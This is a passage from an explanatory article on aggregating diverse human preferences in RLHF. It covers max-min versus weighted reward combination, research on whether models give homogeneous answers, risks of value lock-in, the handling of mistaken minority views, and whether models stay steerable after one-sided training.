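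A deeper problem with comparing groups by their rewards is that people's choices reveal only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but can make the other group look worse off whatever the language model does. Max-min training would then serve only that other group. A weighted sum avoids this problem because the extra 5 raises every answer's total by the same amount, so the ranking of answers doesn't change. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that weighted sums are the only way of combining rewards that always avoids it. Developers who want to protect the worst-off group therefore need a common scale for the groups' rewards, which pairwise choices can't provide.

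Later work has mostly looked for better ways to model different people's preferences separately. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward models for clusters of raters, mixtures of reward models that reproduce the observed disagreement, and rewards for individual users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for individual rewards, comparing a single reward to a single shoe size for all humans. Individual rewards would help a model suggest recipes, but not set a forum's policy, which has to be the same for everyone.

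The experimental evidence is still thin. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, found that separate reward models reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. But they used 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20, so no group was a minority.

### Do different models give the same answers?

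Switching between models may add little variety, because different models tend to give similar answers to the same request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1–0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

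Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request always share a topic and a format. They found that answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of pairs above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That share is well above 20–32%, but a score of 0.8 doesn't by itself mean that two answers express the same idea.

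Jiang and colleagues had also reported that the metaphors for time formed two main clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled some of the original team's answers by content, 90% mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving. The remaining answers used various other images, each of them rare. The answers were therefore strongly concentrated on one image, though time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

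People also often compare time to a river, but nobody has yet checked these answers against a matched set of human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. The evidence on preferences is better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a survey in which the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the models' responses did.

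Models may also give similar answers for reasons other than human feedback, such as shared training data or training on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues did not try to separate these causes, but they found a possible link to feedback. They collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models tracked the average rating less well where raters disagreed. Some of that drop is expected, because contested answers tend to have similar average ratings.

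Changing the prompt can bring back some variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Could majority training hold back moral progress?

The same process that causes a shortage of metaphors could also suppress moral criticism, which would be a more serious problem. Many reforms began as minority views, and *ProgressGym* (2024) gives the abolition of slavery as an example of moral progress. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that attitudes on many issues have changed within a few decades, so our society may be making serious moral mistakes without knowing it. If models repeat today's majority view to billions of people, and developers train later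 models on what those people say and write, these mistakes could become harder to correct. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) calls this *value lock-in*.

In the 80/20 example, about 200 million of every billion answers would give the minority's view at a penalty weight of 1, but only about 950 would at a weight of 0.1.

The majority may also be a majority only among the raters, so a view that is common in the world can be rare in the feedback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2023 finding that models trained with human feedback moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and reflected the opinions of older and religious people less.

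AI could plausibly slow moral change, but the evidence is limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) used a mathematical model and simulations to show how feedback between people and AI can entrench false beliefs. It also found that the range of concepts in real ChatGPT conversations fell around the release of some new model versions, which it describes as partial support. A narrower range of topics in chatbot conversations is also a much smaller change than a society losing the ability to revise its beliefs.

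Reformers need people to be able to find their arguments and hear them stated well, and they need developers to update models as opinion changes. This doesn't require every answer to reflect the exact split of opinion. A model could help by explaining an unpopular argument to someone who would never have met its supporters.

### Harmful and mistaken views

Some minority views are wrong or dangerous, and developers have good reason to let training suppress them. If 20% of raters believed that antibiotics cure colds, a model that matched the split among raters would give bad advice about treating colds one time in five. An example of a dangerous view is that a model should help people make weapons.

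Separating facts from values settles only the easiest cases, because majorities have often seen reformers as mistaken or dangerous. A model can explain what a group believes and why without adopting the belief or acting on it. This is close to *Overton pluralism*, in which a model presents the range of reasonable answers, although someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable.

An apparent minority may also be noise. The 80/20 split could mean that one rater in five always prefers B, or that every rater is unsure and picks B a fifth of the time. Both cases produce the same reward model, but developers can tell them apart by asking each rater ten similar questions. If there is a real minority, about 20% of raters will choose the B-type answer every time. If everyone is unsure, a given rater has about a one in 10 million chance of doing so.

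### Can people steer the model instead?

A model's narrow default matters less if the model can still give another perspective when asked. Dierking and colleagues tested whether models keep this ability after one-sided training. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained three models towards one end at a time.

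The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of training. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when told to answer from the opposite side. In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which option matched the opposite view, so they did not appear to be refusing. Some versions could still argue for that view in their own words after they stopped choosing it, but this ability later declined too.

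In the Llama model, both recognising and following the opposite view had fallen almost to zero. Brief training on recognition alone restored both to over 90% and left the default mostly unchanged. The recognition questions closely resembled the test instructions, which may account for some of the recovery.

Developers of real products train for many aims at once, so their models may lose much less. The experiment still shows that developers can't assume steering will work and should test it separately from the default. Steering also depends on people knowing there is another perspective to ask for.

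### When protection becomes a veto

Training for the worst-off group ignores how large each group is. In the earlier example, the max-min solution is to give each answer half the time, whether the minority is 20% of users or 1%. With a 1% minority, this cuts the share of users who get the answer they need from 99% to 50%. A small group with extreme demands could therefore make the model worse for everyone else, and every group would have a reason to exaggerate its unhappiness.

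Voting theory supports the connection with vetoes. Under the *veto rule*, each voter names their least favourite option, and the option with the fewest such votes wins. An option that 99 voters love and one hates can lose to an option that is everyone's second choice. *Optimal Voting* (2026) considers rules that award points according to each option's place in voters' rankings. It proves that, of these rules, only the veto rule is optimal on average for the worst-off voter in large electorates.

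Developers can compromise between optimising for the average and giving any one group a veto. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a setting that trades worst-group performance against average performance. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes rules that maximise overall welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, with max-min (maximising the welfare of the worst-off) as a special case.

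A limit on harm can protect serious needs without giving every dislike the same power. People with a deadly nut allergy could insist that a recipe mention nuts, which adds only a few words for other users, but people who find meat recipes distasteful could not remove them for everyone. Cases are hard when both sides would suffer serious harm, because then no option stays within the limit for everyone.
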